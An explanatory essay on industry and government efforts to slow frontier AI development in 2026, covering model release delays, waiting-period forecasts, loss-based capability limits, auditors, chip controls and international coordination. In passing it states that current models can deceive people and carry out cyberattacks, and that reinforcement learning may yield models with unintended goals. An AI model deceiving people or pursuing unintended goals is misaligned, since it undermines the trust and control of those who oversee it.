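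OpenAI chose to hold back a model in 2026. Reuters reported that September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer.

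On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment and kept selling its current models.

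Anthropic seems to have suffered no immediate commercial damage. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. But one morning's share price is weak evidence of how a company will fare against its rivals a year later. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic also had three unreleased models in reserve, from August, September and November, the last of them markedly more capable than its best model on sale.

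Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the project's forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its research, so it could keep improving its methods while the training run was on hold.

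These judgements can both be right, because Amodei was describing the company's lead and Lifland was describing the arrival of dangerous AI anywhere. A six-week delay could halve the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. If that delay postpones dangerous AI by three days, it is not worthwhile for one company acting alone unless it helps to persuade others.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of how much such waits would delay later milestones if companies kept to them throughout. The figures for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland.

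| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

All these estimates come from versions of one group's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement doesn't make them much more reliable. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

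### Is a delay worth anything if AI comes anyway?

Barnett and colleagues dismiss barriers to technology, which they say "only delay the inevitable". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study alignment. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn more from them.

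By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would provide about a sixth to a third of the time Amodei wants. Lifland thinks that even two years would be too short, and that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress.

Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive eventually can accept any of these views. Delaying an outcome can be worthwhile even if it is inevitable, just as seat belts are worth wearing even though everyone eventually dies. But the events of 2026 are evidence only about delay, because none of the leading laboratories tried to give up building more capable AI.

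### Would an agreement change the payoffs?

Parekh reports that when Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells them chips, had already disagreed. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had also told OpenAI's staff he might seek a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. It is easy for a company to agree that everyone should slow down, but hard to decide what counts as slowing down and to catch those who don't.

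In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. In its usual form it is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of words or word fragments in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. A related measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power L. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower loss.

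Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process, although he knew competitors would learn from them. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but he had reservations about using loss as the measure because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

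Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. A company could change its training so that its loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

The most serious of these objections is probably that companies could cheat. A company that secretly crossed a limit would gain a stronger model while its rivals waited. As in the earlier arms-race model, an agreement survives only if somebody can detect and punish cheats. Kaplan suggests tracking several other things, including how capable a model is after all its training and how much it speeds up AI research. That would make cheating harder, but outsiders would still have to check the numbers.

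Anthropic has let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, encourages similar steps across the industry. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments do not limit how capable the companies' models may become, so they give no company a reason to expect its rivals to slow down. But auditors already familiar with a company would make a later limit easier to enforce.

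The law may also hinder coordination. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Within a week of his September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Whether or not the suit succeeds, it makes cooperation riskier. A government could reverse the incentive against slowing down by requiring every company to do so, since companies that obey a law don't need to agree with each other.

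Even a perfect agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead, a delay of a year or two would lose them the lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

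Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) gives reason to doubt that negotiations would go well. She notes that countries have signed binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but have managed at best informal cooperation on cyberattacks and other uses of information technology, where the harm is harder to see and inspectors can't count software the way they count missiles. Amodei mentions one modest step since then, however, a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

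### Few chip makers, many copies

A slowdown agreement would be easier to enforce on new models than on existing ones. Few companies supply the advanced chips that training requires, so governments that control those companies can find the largest buyers and restrict what they get. But governments cannot use chip controls to recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded and copied.

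*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that even control over chips is weaker than it looks. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a given model needs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, in many cases far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed more. A rule that covered only training runs above that size would have missed most of these models.

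Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls can cause delay, which is all a slowdown requires. Their case against a permanent ban is more persuasive, because nothing in AI is as hard to replace as the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors can track.

Copying also weakens the argument that someone else will build it. A rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, and one that studies a released product can save some of the work. In those cases the rival has the technology sooner because the leading company built it. Amodei said that one of the main reasons for the delay was to improve security for the next model's weights, so Anthropic evidently takes theft seriously. A company that can't protect a model from its competitors has much less reason to claim that building it first will keep them behind.

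### Countries that use AI without building it

Most countries have never trained a frontier model, and their companies and governments use AI that American and Chinese companies built. If strong inevitability applied to every state, these countries would already be losing their standing among other states.

Horowitz and Kahn explain why some states may not need to keep building more capable AI. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like nuclear weapons. A somewhat better version gives a somewhat larger advantage, whereas acquiring even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They suggest that openly available models a little behind the best could be good enough for most businesses and for core military work such as logistics, intelligence and maintenance. If so, a country needs to be good at using AI far more than it needs its own laboratory.

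They allow for one exception. If superintelligence gave its creator a lasting lead, AI would become much more like the bomb, and countries without it could find themselves where Japan was in 1853. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks people who warn of such a lead have asserted it more than shown it. They rarely specify which capabilities would matter, how large the lead would have to be, or how a better model would make up for weaker factories, energy supplies and alliances. Even if they are right, the warning is of little use to most countries, because a country without the money, chips and engineers for frontier training can't protect itself by deciding to build.

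The more immediate danger for these countries is losing access. In 1914 Russia could no longer import the electrical parts its army needed. A hospital system or army that relied entirely on Anthropic's best models would have had a similar problem in June 2026, when a decision in Washington took the models off the market. A government can reduce that risk without trying to build more capable AI itself, by keeping copies of good open-weight models, buying enough chips to run them, and making sure its own staff know how.
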